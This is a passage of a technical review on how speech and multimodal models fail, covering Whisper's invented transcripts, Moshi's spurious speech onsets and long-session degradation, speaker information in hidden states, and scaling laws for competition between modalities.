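Whisper, which OpenAI released in 2022, transcribes speech but does not hold conversations. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested it on interviews with 437 people, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. They cut the interviews into 13,140 segments averaging 10 seconds and ran them through Whisper in April and May 2023.

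Whisper's invented text often changed from one run to the next, so the researchers looked for segments where the two transcripts differed by several words and were longer than what the person had said. They then checked these by hand and found that Whisper had invented text for 187 segments, or 1.4%. This is probably an undercount, because the method misses inventions that were the same in both runs. Of the 312 transcripts with invented text, the researchers judged that 38% contained something harmful, such as violence, a made-up illness or a link to a website.

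Some of the invented text resembled the end of an online video. After a speaker said that Cinderella danced with the prince, Whisper added "Thank you for watching!" Koenecke and colleagues connect such phrases to reports that OpenAI used Whisper to transcribe over a million hours of YouTube videos for training GPT-4. But those reports concern GPT-4's training data and don't explain what went into Whisper's. The phrases are better evidence that Whisper was trained on online videos, since people say them to viewers and almost never in interviews.

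Probability theory suggests why a recogniser might fall back on such phrases. For a transcript t and a recording a, Bayes' rule gives

P(t | a) = P(a | t) × P(t) / P(a).

With clear speech, P(a | t), how well the recording fits a given transcript, is far higher for the right words than for any others, so it determines the output. With noise or silence, the recording fits many transcripts about equally well, so P(t), how common each transcript was in training, matters more. The correct transcript is then an empty one, but if the training data often paired closing music with "thanks for watching" and seldom with an empty transcript, the model will learn to output that phrase instead.

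The study's findings on pauses fit this account, though the effect is modest. Whisper invented text for 1.7% of the segments from people with aphasia and 1.2% of those from the comparison group. On average, 41% of a segment contained no detectable voice in the aphasia group, compared with 15% in the comparison group. Using a statistical model that accounted for the number of words and the speaker's background, the researchers estimated that going from 15% to 41% without voice raises the odds of invented text by about 28%.

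In December 2023 the researchers ran the 187 segments again, and Whisper invented text for only 12. Such a large drop is unlikely to be chance, because 83% of the earlier transcripts of these segments contained invented text. The researchers attribute the drop to updates to Whisper in late November. They also found no invented text when they gave the same segments to services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and RevAI, and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. That comparison favours the competitors, because the researchers had picked the segments Whisper failed on, and another recogniser might fail on different ones.

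Later researchers tested recordings with no speech, where any output is an invention. Barański and colleagues, in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025), found that the type and length of the sound affected how often Whisper invented text. They compiled its most frequent inventions into a "Bag of Hallucinations", a list that other programs can use as a filter. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) reports that Barański's team found an overall hallucination rate of 40.3% for Whisper large-v3, and says the output included subtitle-style phrases, applause markers and spelled-out animal noises.

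Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, measured 86.9% for the same model on a different set of sounds. Recognisers from other developers also fail this way. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), which is about whispered speech rather than the Whisper model, reports rates of 25% to 36% for four of them on a set of noise recordings.

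| Model | Source of the test | Recordings given invented text |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3 | Barański and colleagues | 40.3% |
| Whisper large-v3 | Aparin and colleagues | 86.9%, or 27.3% after their correction |
| Whisper small | Aparin and colleagues | 72.6%, or 14.1% after their correction |
| Qwen3-ASR | *Whisper-Aware LLM* | 25.2% |
| Seed-ASR | *Whisper-Aware LLM* | 25.2% |
| Funasr-ASR | *Whisper-Aware LLM* | 29.3% |
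| Qwen2-Audio, fine-tuned | *Whisper-Aware LLM* | 35.5% |

The two results for large-v3 differ by a factor of two, so even a careful audit gives a rate only for the recordings it used, not for the model in general. For the same reason, the table does not show how Whisper ranks against its competitors.

The corrections suggest where the error arises. Aparin and colleagues found that a simple linear test on the numbers Whisper's encoder computes for each recording could help predict when Whisper would invent text. Adjusting those numbers produced the lower rates in the table but slightly reduced accuracy on real speech. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) reports that changing a few attention heads, components that control which parts of the input the model draws on, cut inventions on non-speech audio by over 80%. Whisper therefore seems to pick up relevant signs in the sound but write a sentence anyway.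 Small repairs to a finished model remove most of the inventions, so learning from both sound and text does not make them unavoidable.

Whisper's errors can also spread through training data. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) notes that developers trained Distil-Whisper and Kotoba-Whisper on Whisper's transcripts, and warns that a defect may pass from one model to the next. Defects do not necessarily carry over, however. *Calm-Whisper* cites a finding that Distil-Whisper invents less text than Whisper on long recordings. A voice model trained on audio that Whisper transcribed could likewise learn to associate silence or music with sentences that nobody spoke.

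### Subtitles in Veo 3's videos

Google's Veo 3 generates video and sound together from a written description. In *Flow 6/09/25 Update* (2025), a notice to users of its video-making tool Flow, Google acknowledged that "Speech can trigger subtitles", so a video with speech can also contain unwanted text in the picture. The company said it was working on the problem.

Google did not give a cause, but many online videos with speech have subtitles in the picture itself. Suppose that subtitles appear in 20% of the training clips with speech and 1% of those without. A model that reproduced these proportions would add subtitles to one in five clips with dialogue, whether or not the user wanted them. A request to leave them out would have to override this learned pattern.

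Outsiders can test whether dialogue triggers the subtitles by giving Veo 3 the same descriptions with and without dialogue and counting the clips with subtitles. This is easier than testing the random music in ChatGPT. To trace the subtitles to the training data, Google would have to train a version on videos without them. If a silent video model trained on the original clips also drew subtitles under people who appeared to be talking, learning to generate sound could not be the cause.

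## Measurements inside open speech models

Nobody outside OpenAI or Google can check whether training data caused the music in ChatGPT's voice or the subtitles in Veo 3's videos. But some developers publish the weights of their speech models, so researchers can read the numbers computed at each layer, look up the probability the model gave to each token, and replay a conversation with one thing changed. Three 2026 studies examine Moshi, the voice model from the French laboratory Kyutai, and similar models.

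### Three streams that advance together

Défossez, Mazaré and colleagues (2024) describe Moshi, a full-duplex model that works in steps of 80 milliseconds. Each step has 17 tokens: one text token for the words Moshi is saying, eight audio tokens for Moshi's own sound, and eight for the sound from the user's microphone. A large network, which began as the 7-billion-parameter text model Helium, takes in all the earlier steps and produces a vector from which Moshi picks its text token. A smaller network then picks the audio tokens one after another, each depending on the ones before it.

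Moshi writes each word as text slightly before or while saying it, a method its developers call "Inner Monologue". They found that this greatly improved the quality of its speech. Moshi does not write out the user's words, because transcribing them in real time would have required a separate speech recogniser.

Nothing in Moshi's token sequence marks whose turn it is. A text chatbot stops computing after its answer, but Moshi produces nine tokens at every step, 12.5 times a second, even while the user talks. To stay silent, it has to keep generating text tokens that are padding and audio tokens that decode to near silence. Even in conversational English speech, about 65% of the text tokens are padding. Forcing the token that normally comes just before a word makes Moshi start talking immediately.

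In training, Moshi learns to predict both sides of the conversation. The loss at each step is

L = L(text) + Σ αₖLₖ / Σ αₖ, summed over the 16 audio tokens,

where αₖ is 100 for the two phonetic tokens, one per speaker, and 1 for the 14 acoustic tokens. The acoustic tokens, which carry most of the detail of a voice, thus make up 14/214 of the weight on audio, or about 6.5%. In live use, the software discards Moshi's predictions for the user's side and puts in the real sound from the microphone.

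### How Moshi keeps its own voice

Most of Moshi's training taught it to handle any voice. Its developers first trained it on 7 million hours of audio with all the speakers in a single stream. As with AudioLM, this favored continuing whichever voice the model had just received. They then separated the speakers in these recordings and picked one at random to take Moshi's side. Next, they picked Moshi's side at random in 2,000 hours of phone calls with each caller on a separate channel. Up to this point, the voice on Moshi's side changed from one example to the next.

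The last stage of training used more than 20,000 hours of synthetic conversations. Moshi's side always used one actor's voice, while the user's voice varied at random. Based on experiments on voice consistency, Défossez and colleagues report that this was enough to guarantee "almost surely" that Moshi does not use another voice. They needed no further control while the model was running, whereas OpenAI added a classifier that ends the conversation when GPT-4o's voice changes.

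Moshi's design probably makes it less likely to mimic users. GPT-4o may have done so because it confused its own turn with the user's. Moshi is less prone to that mistake because the user's audio and its own occupy separate places at every step, so a cough cannot make it unclear which side the next token belongs to. Moshi could still copy the user's voice, because that voice remains in its input. To prepare Moshi for hearing itself through a user's microphone, the developers mixed a faint, delayed copy of its speech into the user's side of some training examples.

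The result shows that a model trained on text and sound together can continue arbitrary voices after its main training run, yet almost always keep to one voice after fine-tuning. It does not show which of these measures kept the model to one voice.

### How much of the speaker remains inside the model

In *Privacy-Preserving End-to-End Full-Duplex Speech Dialogue Models*, Kuzmin, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested whether the user could be identified from the hidden states of Moshi and SALM-Duplex, another full-duplex model. Hidden states are the vectors that each layer passes to the next. They played both models recordings of people reading aloud, then trained a separate speaker-recognition network on the hidden states.

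They measured its success by the equal error rate. A speaker-recognition system scores a pair of recordings and accepts them as the same person if the score passes a threshold. Raising the threshold makes the system reject more true matches but accept fewer false ones. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the share of true matches rejected equals the share of false matches accepted. A perfect system would score 0%, and guessing would score 50%.

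| Model and form of input | First layer | Last layer | Average of all layers | Average after anonymising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moshi, codec tokens | 7.3% | 6.4% | 6.4% | 36.9% |
| SALM-Duplex, codec tokens | 7.5% | 20.1% | 11.2% | 41.0% |
| SALM-Duplex, continuous vectors | 24.6% | 32.1% | 28.5% | 34.6% |

Kuzmin and colleagues call Moshi's 6.4% error rate "near-perfect identification". That description is fair for comparing two recordings, but a search through 1,000 strangers at the same threshold would produce about 64 false matches. They also expect a stronger attacker to identify speakers more accurately than theirs did, so the real leak may be larger.

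The form of the input seems to matter a great deal. SALM-Duplex normally uses an encoder taken from a speech recogniser, and training for speech recognition encourages an encoder to keep the words and discard the voice. When the researchers replaced this encoder with a codec built to reproduce sound faithfully, the error rate fell from 28.5% to 11.2%. Both versions combine speech with a language model, so that combination alone cannot explain the difference. However, the new encoder required retraining, which may have contributed to the drop. The researchers had also built their own version of SALM-Duplex, so the original may give somewhat different figures.

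The researchers disguised the speaker's voice in real time with a program called Stream-Voice-Anon. For Moshi and the usual form of SALM-Duplex, it altered the sound before the model received it. For the codec version, it altered the tokens. All three error rates rose well above 30%, though none reached 50%. The protection also weakened as a conversation went on. On a scale where 1 means that recordings cannot be linked to the same speaker, Moshi's score fell from 0.83 to 0.67 over about 10 turns.

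The disguise made Moshi worse at conversation. A measure of the meaning of its replies fell from 0.50 to 0.39, its average delay rose from 0.50 to 0.72 seconds, and it took its turn successfully 72% of the time instead of 85%. If Moshi did mimic a user after this treatment, it would presumably copy the disguised voice rather than the user's real one.

These measurements show that Moshi has the information it would need to imitate a user, but not that it tends to do so. The researchers trained the recognition network to find differences between speakers, and it can find them whether or not Moshi uses them to generate speech. Moshi was also trained to predict the user's next sounds, which is another reason for its hidden states to retain the user's voice. That training may explain why the error rate stays low through Moshi's last layer but rises in SALM-Duplex.

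The 6.4%, together with the voice-consistency result, is evidence against a direct link between the information a model contains and its behaviour. Moshi contains detailed information about the user's voice but still almost always speaks in its own. Researchers could test whether this information ever affects the output by replacing the part of the hidden states that identifies the speaker with the same part from another person, keeping the words unchanged, and measuring whether Moshi's voice becomes more like that person's.

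### Speech that starts in silence

Full-duplex models can also start talking when nobody has said anything. In *Causal Analysis and Mitigation of Spurious Onsets in Full-Duplex Speech LLMs*, Nishi (2026) tested this with Moshi and PersonaPlex, NVIDIA's fine-tuned version of Moshi. Nishi asked each model for a one-sentence joke, let it finish, and then played it five minutes of digital silence, in which every measurement in the recording is zero. Moshi started talking again in 12 of 40 runs and PersonaPlex in 11 of 40. The new speech began between 27 and 268 seconds after the joke ended.

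One possible cause is plain bad luck. If the model gives speech a small, constant probability h at each step, the chance that it starts at least once in n steps is

1 − (1 − h)ⁿ.

Five minutes contain 3,750 steps, so a model with about a one in 10,500 chance of breaking the silence at each step would do so in 30% of runs. If that were the cause, a developer could fix the problem by forbidding tokens with very low probabilities.

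Nishi read the probabilities from the models and found that one step before each of the 23 times speech started, the probability of a word was at most 3.5 in 10 billion. At the next step, it was at least 96%. If the probability had stayed at the earlier level, about one run in 770,000 would have contained any speech. Forbidding unlikely tokens can't prevent these starts, because speech has become the most likely choice by the time it starts.

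Nishi attributes the jumps to the model's own earlier output. The model predicts each step from the ones before it, including the steps of near silence, and small differences can build up until speech is almost certain. The design supports this explanation well because every run received the same request and the same zeros, so the differences between runs must come from the tokens the model sampled.

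This does not explain why a history of silence leads to speech at all. Training data may be part of the reason. In recorded phone calls, somebody usually breaks a long silence. Kyutai transcribed its 7 million hours of audio with Whisper large-v3, which often invents sentences when a recording contains no speech, so some of Moshi's training examples may have paired silence with words. Retraining Moshi on examples with long, correctly transcribed silences would test both ideas.

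Blocking every jump in probability would also block real answers, which begin in the same way. Nishi's solution is to ask whether the model would be about to say the same thing if the user's last request had been silent. When the model is about to speak, the program compares two sets of probabilities for the next text token: p, computed with the user's real audio, and q, computed with the request muted. Both versions share the text that the model has produced so far. The difference between them is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

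D = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m), with m = (p + q)/2,

where KL is a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another. D is zero if muting the user makes no difference. The program blocks the speech if D falls below a threshold and allows it otherwise.

Nishi set the threshold on 100 conversations per model and tested it on 400 more, this time with quiet microphone noise instead of perfect silence. The test set contained 225 unprompted starts from Moshi and 95 from PersonaPlex. All of them had a lower D than any real answer, meaning that muting the user changed the model's predictions much less.

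The method suppresses at least 98.68% of Moshi's unprompted starts and 96.90% of PersonaPlex's. These published figures are lower confidence bounds, and they match what one would calculate if the method had caught all 225 of Moshi's unprompted starts and all 95 of PersonaPlex's. By the same calculation, it blocked one of Moshi's 400 real answers and none of PersonaPlex's.

In the noisy test, Moshi broke the silence in about 56% of conversations and PersonaPlex in 24%, counting each conversation once. In perfect silence, their rates were nearly equal, at 30% and 27.5%. Nishi concludes from the silent test that PersonaPlex's extra training helped only slightly, but the benefit appears larger in the noisy test.

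Neither test shows how often, when a model starts speaking in everyday conversation, the start is unrelated to the user. In the silent runs, every start was unrelated by design because the user made no new sound. Nishi used a single request and noise from one microphone. The method can also mute the wrong words. If a user says "Speak in ten seconds; ignore me until then" and keeps talking, muting only the latest words leaves the original request in place, and the program may block the reply the user asked for.

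The check takes less than 61 milliseconds in 95% of cases on a powerful graphics card, so it fits within one of Moshi's steps. The check requires the model's probabilities, so only OpenAI can run it on ChatGPT's voice.

### Conversations that break down after several minutes

In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Long-Session Degradation in Full-Duplex Speech Models*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) held 90 conversations with each of four open models, aiming for 10 minutes each. Software played the user. A speech recogniser transcribed the model's replies, a language model wrote the user's next line about an everyday topic such as cooking or house plants, and a speech synthesiser converted it to speech. If the model failed to answer within three seconds, the simulated user rephrased the question, and three failures in a row ended the session.

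The researchers scored each minute separately. Another language model rated the replies from 1 to 5. Five people also rated a sample of the conversations with three of the models and gave broadly similar scores. The researchers then transcribed the model's speech and counted how many words differed from the text the model produced alongside it. They also compared the model's voice with its voice in the first minute, giving higher scores to closer matches.

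| Model | Quality of replies | Words that differ between text and speech | Match with own first-minute voice | Questions left unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moshi | 4.77 → 2.00 | 2.5% → 6.4% | 0.682 → 0.560 | 2.7% → 92.6% |
| PersonaPlex | 4.90 → 1.08 | 5.8% → 97.9% | 0.733 → 0.284 | 0% → 29.9% |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 4.83 → 4.30 | 2.4% → 15.5% | 0.775 → 0.734 | 7.8% → 75.8% |
| Raon-SpeechChat | 4.62 → 1.03 | 10.1% → 98.7% | 0.816 → 0.234 | 0.4% → 36.2% |

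The table compares the first minute with the tenth, except that the voice scores start in the second minute and Moshi's figures for text and voice end in the ninth. The late figures come only from sessions that lasted that long. Few of Moshi's did, since 87 of its 90 sessions ended early.

The four models failed in different ways. MiniCPM-o 4.5 mostly stopped answering, though the replies it still gave were good. Moshi answered reasonably well for eight minutes, then its share of unanswered questions jumped from 13% to 70% within a minute. In one earlier exchange, it said "I've got a few things" eight times in a row, and the simulated user asked whether the audio had glitched. Text models can also get stuck in loops like this.

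PersonaPlex and Raon-SpeechChat gradually stopped making sense. In one case, Raon-SpeechChat generated text stating that picnic invitations had been sent and that it would confirm with Sarah, while its speech was partly nonsense. Developers reported a similar fault in OpenAI's Realtime API, where the transcript didn't match the audio. In the open models, researchers could compare the text and speech minute by minute, and they found that the mismatch grew with the length of the conversation. A text-only model can't fail this way because it has only one output.

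A falling voice score means that the model sounds less like itself, but not necessarily more like the user. Because the simulated user had the same voice throughout, the researchers could check for mimicry by also comparing the late recordings with that voice.

PersonaPlex takes its voice from a sample at the start of the session, but its memory covers only the last four minutes. Its voice score fell from 0.698 in the fourth minute to 0.327 in the eighth, which may be because the sample was no longer in its memory. Moshi has the same four-minute memory but learned its voice in training, and its score fell only from 0.654 to 0.590 over the same period.

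Kim and colleagues suspected that the growing history was causing most of the decline. To test this, they kept the weights of three of the models unchanged and deleted all of the history except the opening prompt, roughly the last 10 seconds and, in some cases, the first few steps. They did not run this test on Moshi. In minutes nine and ten, PersonaPlex's quality score rose from 1.29 to 4.28, and its share of mismatched words fell from 44.3% to 5.8%. Raon-SpeechChat's quality score rose from 1.63 to 3.76. The share of MiniCPM-o 4.5 sessions cut short fell from two-thirds to zero, though the model still left 30.5% of questions unanswered.

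This is strong evidence that the history caused the problem, because each model had the same weights in both conditions. Whatever mixed training did to those weights, the models could still hold a decent conversation after 10 minutes when they had less history. The test does not show which part of the history was responsible, because the deletion removed both the user's speech and the model's.

Deleting the history also removes the model's record of what the user said. The researchers therefore trained small additions to the three models on conversations of about 10 minutes, using the models' own behaviour in short conversations as the target. This helped for about 10 minutes. By minutes 19 and 20, Raon-SpeechChat's quality had dropped to 1.06 and MiniCPM-o 4.5's to 1.00. The length of the training conversations therefore seems to limit how long the improvement lasts.

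A second version compressed each second of older conversation into a single token. With this version, PersonaPlex scored 3.53 and Raon-SpeechChat 3.29 after 20 minutes, but MiniCPM-o 4.5 became much worse at recalling facts from earlier in the conversation.

### Separating continuous generation from mixed training

In a 10-minute conversation, Moshi runs for 7,500 steps and generates nine tokens at each, or 67,500 in all. If Moshi spoke half the time, a chatbot would need about 1,000 text tokens to write the same words. In training, a model mostly predicts the next token of recordings that people or other programs made. In use, it has to continue from tokens it generated itself, and a full-duplex model such as Moshi generates far more of them without a break. It never reaches the end of an answer, where a text chatbot would stop and wait.

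Nishi's silent runs and Kim and colleagues' deletion test both suggest that this continuous operation is a cause. In Nishi's runs, the models themselves determined when speech began. In the deletion test, shortening the history removed much of the failure without changing the weights. Mixed training may still contribute. Audio tokens make the history much longer than text would, and Kim and colleagues suggest that sound details and control tokens make it harder to process. But they did not run a text-only model through an equally long history, so their results can't show how much mixed training adds.

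Full-duplex models also tend to reason less well than speech models that take turns. *Decoupling Conversational Dynamics in Full-Duplex Spoken Models through Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) offers two explanations. Deciding at every moment whether to speak may draw a model towards short-range decisions, while reasoning requires long, orderly chains of steps. Developers also often teach conversational timing with recorded phone calls, including the ones Kyutai used, in which people chat casually instead of answering questions carefully. Both kinds of model handle speech and text, so combining the two cannot by itself explain the gap.

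Li and colleagues tried to avoid the loss by training a model's timing only in short stretches around interruptions, changes of speaker and brief responses such as "uh-huh". They report better timing and about the same performance on reasoning and factual questions. If others can repeat this, a model can listen and speak at the same time without reasoning less well. The result does not distinguish between their two explanations, because the new method changes both what the model learns from the phone calls and how much of its behaviour the training affects.

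An older model, dGSLM, could provide one of the missing controls. Défossez and colleagues describe it as handling two speakers in separate streams, like Moshi, but learning from sound without the help of a text model. Researchers could give it several minutes of silence on the user's side and count how often it starts to speak. If it breaks the silence as often as Moshi does, training on text is not necessary for the failure. If it stays silent, the result would be harder to interpret, because dGSLM also differs from Moshi in size, training data and the kind of audio tokens it uses.

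## Theory and scaling laws: when modalities compete for one network

Open speech models can break down because of what builds up during a long conversation, but mixed training may also have weakened their weights beforehand. Researchers have studied this possibility through proofs about small networks and scaling laws, which are formulas that predict a model's loss from its size and training data.

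### How one modality can set back another

A network has a limited number of weights. If it uses some of them for timbre and pronunciation, fewer remain for facts and grammar. This problem should shrink as the network grows.

Two modalities can also push the same weights in opposite directions. Training calculates a gradient, a list of numbers that describes how each weight affects the loss, and moves the weights a small step the opposite way. Let g_T be the gradient of the text loss, g_S the gradient of the speech loss, and η the size of the step. When the model learns from both at once, its text loss changes by about

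ΔL(text) ≈ −η (g_T · g_T + g_T · g_S).

The first product is the improvement from training on text alone. The second is negative if the gradients conflict. Suppose a model has only two weights, with gradients of (1, 0) for text and (−2, 1) for speech. The bracket equals 1 − 2 = −1, so the step makes the model worse at text. If the speech gradient were a quarter as long, the bracket would equal 0.5, and the model would still improve at text, but half as fast as with text alone.

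Models also learn some modalities faster than others. *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models* (Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues, 2023) reports on more than 250 training experiments, most with models of up to 6.7 billion parameters. In one run, a 2.7-billion-parameter model learning speech and text stopped improving on speech for about 15,000 steps. The average loss over a whole dataset kept falling smoothly, which hid such pauses. Larger models paused less, which suggests that limited capacity was partly responsible.

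### A proof about small classifiers

Huang, Lin and colleagues (2022) proved in *Modality Competition* that, in a simple classifier, modalities can compete even if they share no trainable weights. Each example has two parts, such as a picture and a description of the same product. Each part has its own one-layer encoder, which scores the possible classes, and the network adds the two sets of scores. Usually either part is enough to identify the class, but in a small share of examples one part gives only weak evidence for it, so a good classifier needs both encoders.

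Huang and colleagues proved that an encoder trained alone learns the features of its modality well. When gradient descent trains encoders for different modalities together, only some of them learn enough. Those are the encoders whose random starting weights happen to match their data better.

The formula for the gradient suggests why. For one example, the gradient for a weight vector w that scores the right class is

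−(1 − p) × σ′(w · x) × x,

where x is that encoder's part of the example, p is the probability that the whole network gives the right class, and σ′ is the slope of the function that turns the encoder's sum into a score. With 10 classes, p starts at about 0.1, so the first factor is 0.9. Once one encoder has raised p to 0.99, the factor is 0.01 for both, and the slower encoder learns from a signal 90 times weaker. The slope makes an early lead grow. While the sums are small, doubling w · x at least quadruples σ′.

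The researchers also trained a product classifier on images and text. It did worse than the best classifier trained on one modality. When they tested the jointly trained image encoder on its own, its accuracy was zero on some classes, including "fabric" and "business".

This proof does not apply directly to a voice assistant. In the classifier, both modalities predict the same label, so learning from one can leave little training signal for the other. A generative model has a separate target for every token, and predicting a word correctly does not reduce the loss on the next audio token. The closest parallel is when the wording of a question about a picture gives away the answer. Once a model can guess the answer from the words, using the picture does little to reduce the loss further.

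### Why Chameleon's training diverged

Chameleon, a model that Meta released in 2024, learned text and images together from the start. It represents both as discrete tokens in one vocabulary, and a function called softmax converts its raw scores z into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ), summed over every token j in the vocabulary.

If every score rises by the same amount c, the top and bottom of the softmax fraction are both multiplied by exp(c), so the probabilities stay the same. Attention also uses softmax, to weight earlier tokens. *Linearizing Vision Transformer with Test-Time Training* (2026) relies on the same property in attention.

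The loss does not penalise a general upward drift in the model's scores. In a network that shares all its weights, learning from either text or images can enlarge the activations, the numbers in the hidden states, and the loss alone may not bring them down. Computers store large numbers less precisely. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in AI training, 300 and 301 round to the same number. A difference of 1 between two scores should change the odds by a factor of about 2.7, so this rounding can distort both the predictions and the gradients.

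*Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026), a review, reports that Chameleon diverged after about 20% of training unless its developers used query-key normalisation. When a run diverges, its loss rises uncontrollably.

Attention calculates a score from two vectors, a query q from the current token and a key k from an earlier one:

q · k = |q| × |k| × cos θ,

where θ is the angle between them. If both vectors double in length, the score quadruples even though their directions haven't changed. Query-key normalisation rescales the vectors before multiplying them, so growing activations no longer inflate the score. Meta also used a z-loss, a penalty on the square of log Σ exp(zⱼ). Adding c to every score raises this logarithm by c, so the penalty discourages the drift that softmax ignores.

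According to the review, these measures are preconditions for training large models of Chameleon's kind rather than "generic transformer tricks". But *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (2026) describes much the same problem in a model for tabular data. The factors that multiply its attention scores kept growing, and then the gradients and loss suddenly jumped. Query-key normalisation helped there too. Runaway growth therefore does not require a mixture of text and images, though a mixture may make it more likely. Aghajanyan and colleagues found that sudden jumps in the gradient were more common in larger models and for pairs of modalities that competed more strongly.

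If training diverges, a developer will notice and fix it before release, so divergence cannot directly explain why a finished assistant misbehaves. Competition between modalities that only makes learning less efficient is harder to notice, and researchers use scaling laws to try to measure it.

### The 2023 law and the competition barrier

For one modality, Aghajanyan and colleagues used a standard formula:

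L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β.

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited size and data. The second term is the extra loss from a model of limited size, and the third is the extra loss from limited data. The researchers estimated A, B, E, α and β from their training runs.

For two modalities, with equal numbers of tokens D₁ and D₂, their law is

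L(N, D₁, D₂) = ½ [L₁(N, D₁) + L₂(N, D₂)] − C + A′ / N^α′ + B′ / (D₁ + D₂)^β′.

The first part is the average loss of two separate models, each with N parameters. C is the synergy constant, the most that learning both modalities together can lower that average. The last two terms measure competition and shrink as the model and dataset grow. Each pair of modalities has its own values of C, A′, B′, α′ and β′.

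The joint model beats the average of the separate models when

C > A′ / N^α′ + B′ / (D₁ + D₂)^β′.

The researchers call this outcome synergy and the opposite outcome competition. The two sides are equal along a curve of model sizes and amounts of data, which they call the competition barrier. To find the cheapest point on it, they minimised the computing cost, about 6ND operations, where D now stands for all the tokens. At that point, calculus gives

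α′ × A′ / N^α′ = β′ × B′ / D^β′,

so neither more parameters nor more data would be a cheaper way across. For speech and text, the fitted law put this point at 28.35 billion parameters and 45.12 billion tokens, or about 7.7 × 10²¹ operations.

The published constants for speech alone are E = 3.02, A = 154.45, α = 0.31, B = 205.10 and β = 0.24. At the barrier, half of the tokens are speech, so a separate speech model would have a loss of

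3.02 + 0.09 + 0.67 = 3.78.

The published constants for text give an implausible loss of about 19.4. Guessing at random from the vocabulary of 65,536 tokens would give 11.1, so at least one constant must be a misprint or use different units.

The paper does not give the constants for the pair, but the barrier point is enough for an illustration. If α′ and β′ were both 0.25, each competition term would equal C/2 at the barrier. With a tenth of the parameters and the same data, the first term would grow by a factor of 1.78, the two terms would add up to 1.39C, and the joint model's loss would be 0.39C above the separate models' average loss. With 10 times the parameters, it would be 0.22C below that average.

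To test the prediction, the researchers trained models with 350 million, 2.7 billion and 30 billion parameters on speech, text or both, using 50 billion tokens for the largest. They report that the 30-billion-parameter joint model crossed the barrier. This is a good test because they had fitted the law to models of at most 6.7 billion parameters, but it covers only one pair of modalities, with one run at 30 billion. The chart of the result is also confusing, because its caption treats a ratio below 1 as success, while a better joint model should push the ratio, as defined there, above 1.

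The law also averages the two losses. If the text loss rose by 0.05 and the speech loss fell by 0.10, the law would count this as synergy even though the model had become worse at text. The speech tokens were phonetic, and the researchers had tried to remove music from the recordings, so their result provides little evidence about how competition affects voice mimicry or unwanted music.

### Which modality loses most

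Later researchers measured each modality's loss separately. Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures*, trained 268 models on text, images and audio, with up to 8.3 billion parameters and 150 billion tokens. The models were mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few of their sub-networks. For modality m, their law is

Lₘ = Eₘ + Aₘ / [N × exp(cₘ(1 − hₘ))]^αₘ + Bₘ / [Dₘ × exp(Σ vₖₘhₖ)]^βₘ,

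where hₘ is the modality's share of the training tokens and the sum covers the other modalities k. The coefficient cₘ measures how other data changes the capacity available to m. The coefficient vₖₘ measures how data from modality k changes the value of m's own data, and it can differ from vₘₖ. Negative values mean harm. The full law also discounts repeated data. For images, a second pass is worth 63% of a pass over new data, and a third is worth 23%.

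One of their mixtures contained 100 billion tokens of text and 25 billion each of images and audio. Putting the fitted coefficients into the formula gives these values:

| Modality | Share of training tokens | Value of its data, compared with training alone | Effective share of the model's parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 67% | 93% | 86% |
| Images | 17% | 69% | 49% |
| Audio | 17% | 82% | 21% |

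The last column means that the model learns audio about as well as a network a fifth of its size would, apart from the effect on the data. It does not mean that audio uses only a fifth of the network, since the researchers found that all three modalities used nearly the same sub-networks in nearly the same proportions. The part of the audio loss that comes from limited size increases by about 66%, compared with 5% for text, so a developer who checked only the text loss would miss most of the damage.

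The evidence for capacity sharing is stronger than the evidence for effects between particular modalities. When the researchers removed the capacity coefficients, the law's average error grew by 38%. When they removed the directional coefficients, it hardly changed, although the worst error rose from 2.16% to 2.61%. They also refitted the law five times on random subsets of the runs:

| Effect on learning | All runs | Average of five refits |
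|---|---|---|
| Images on audio | −0.80 | −0.83 ± 0.17 |
| Text on images | −0.58 | −0.61 ± 0.09 |
| Images on text | −0.56 | −0.60 ± 0.10 |
| Text on audio | −0.10 | −0.24 ± 0.12 |
| Audio on text | +0.15 | +0.04 ± 0.29 |
| Audio on images | +0.13 | −0.01 ± 0.21 |

Images consistently made the other two harder to learn. The effects of audio on text and images could be positive, negative or zero.

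This law differs from the 2023 law mainly in having no synergy constant. Khandelwal and colleagues argue that with unlimited text and an unlimited model, adding other modalities should not change the lowest possible loss on text. For text and images, all the relevant coefficients are negative, so a larger model reduces the harm but never turns it into a benefit.

The 2026 study's measurements do not contradict the 30-billion-parameter result, because its largest model had 12.6 billion parameters, and the 2023 law also predicts competition between speech and text at that size with a similar amount of data. The studies also used different architectures and audio tokens. A direct test would measure text and speech losses separately in models above and below the predicted barrier.

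The researchers checked their predictions on the 12.6-billion-parameter model and two others. Eight of the nine losses were within 2.6% of the predicted values. The ninth was 7.2% higher than predicted. It was the text loss of a finished text model after further training on mostly images and audio. The law seems less reliable when the data changes abruptly.

### Data that comes in pairs

The laws above count how much of each modality a model sees, but not how often the two appear together. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws*, isolated this by holding the amount of data per modality fixed and changing only the share of paired examples:

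p = 2n / (D₁ + D₂),

where n is the number of pairs and D₁ and D₂ count the examples of each modality. With 10,000 images and 10,000 recordings, of which 2,500 images have a matching recording, p is 25%.

In one of their three tasks, a model saw images of digits, heard spoken digits and had to produce four digits. It could find one from the image, one from the recording and one from either. The fourth was the last digit of the sum of a number in the image and a number in the recording. Unpaired examples helped with the first three answers but never with the fourth.

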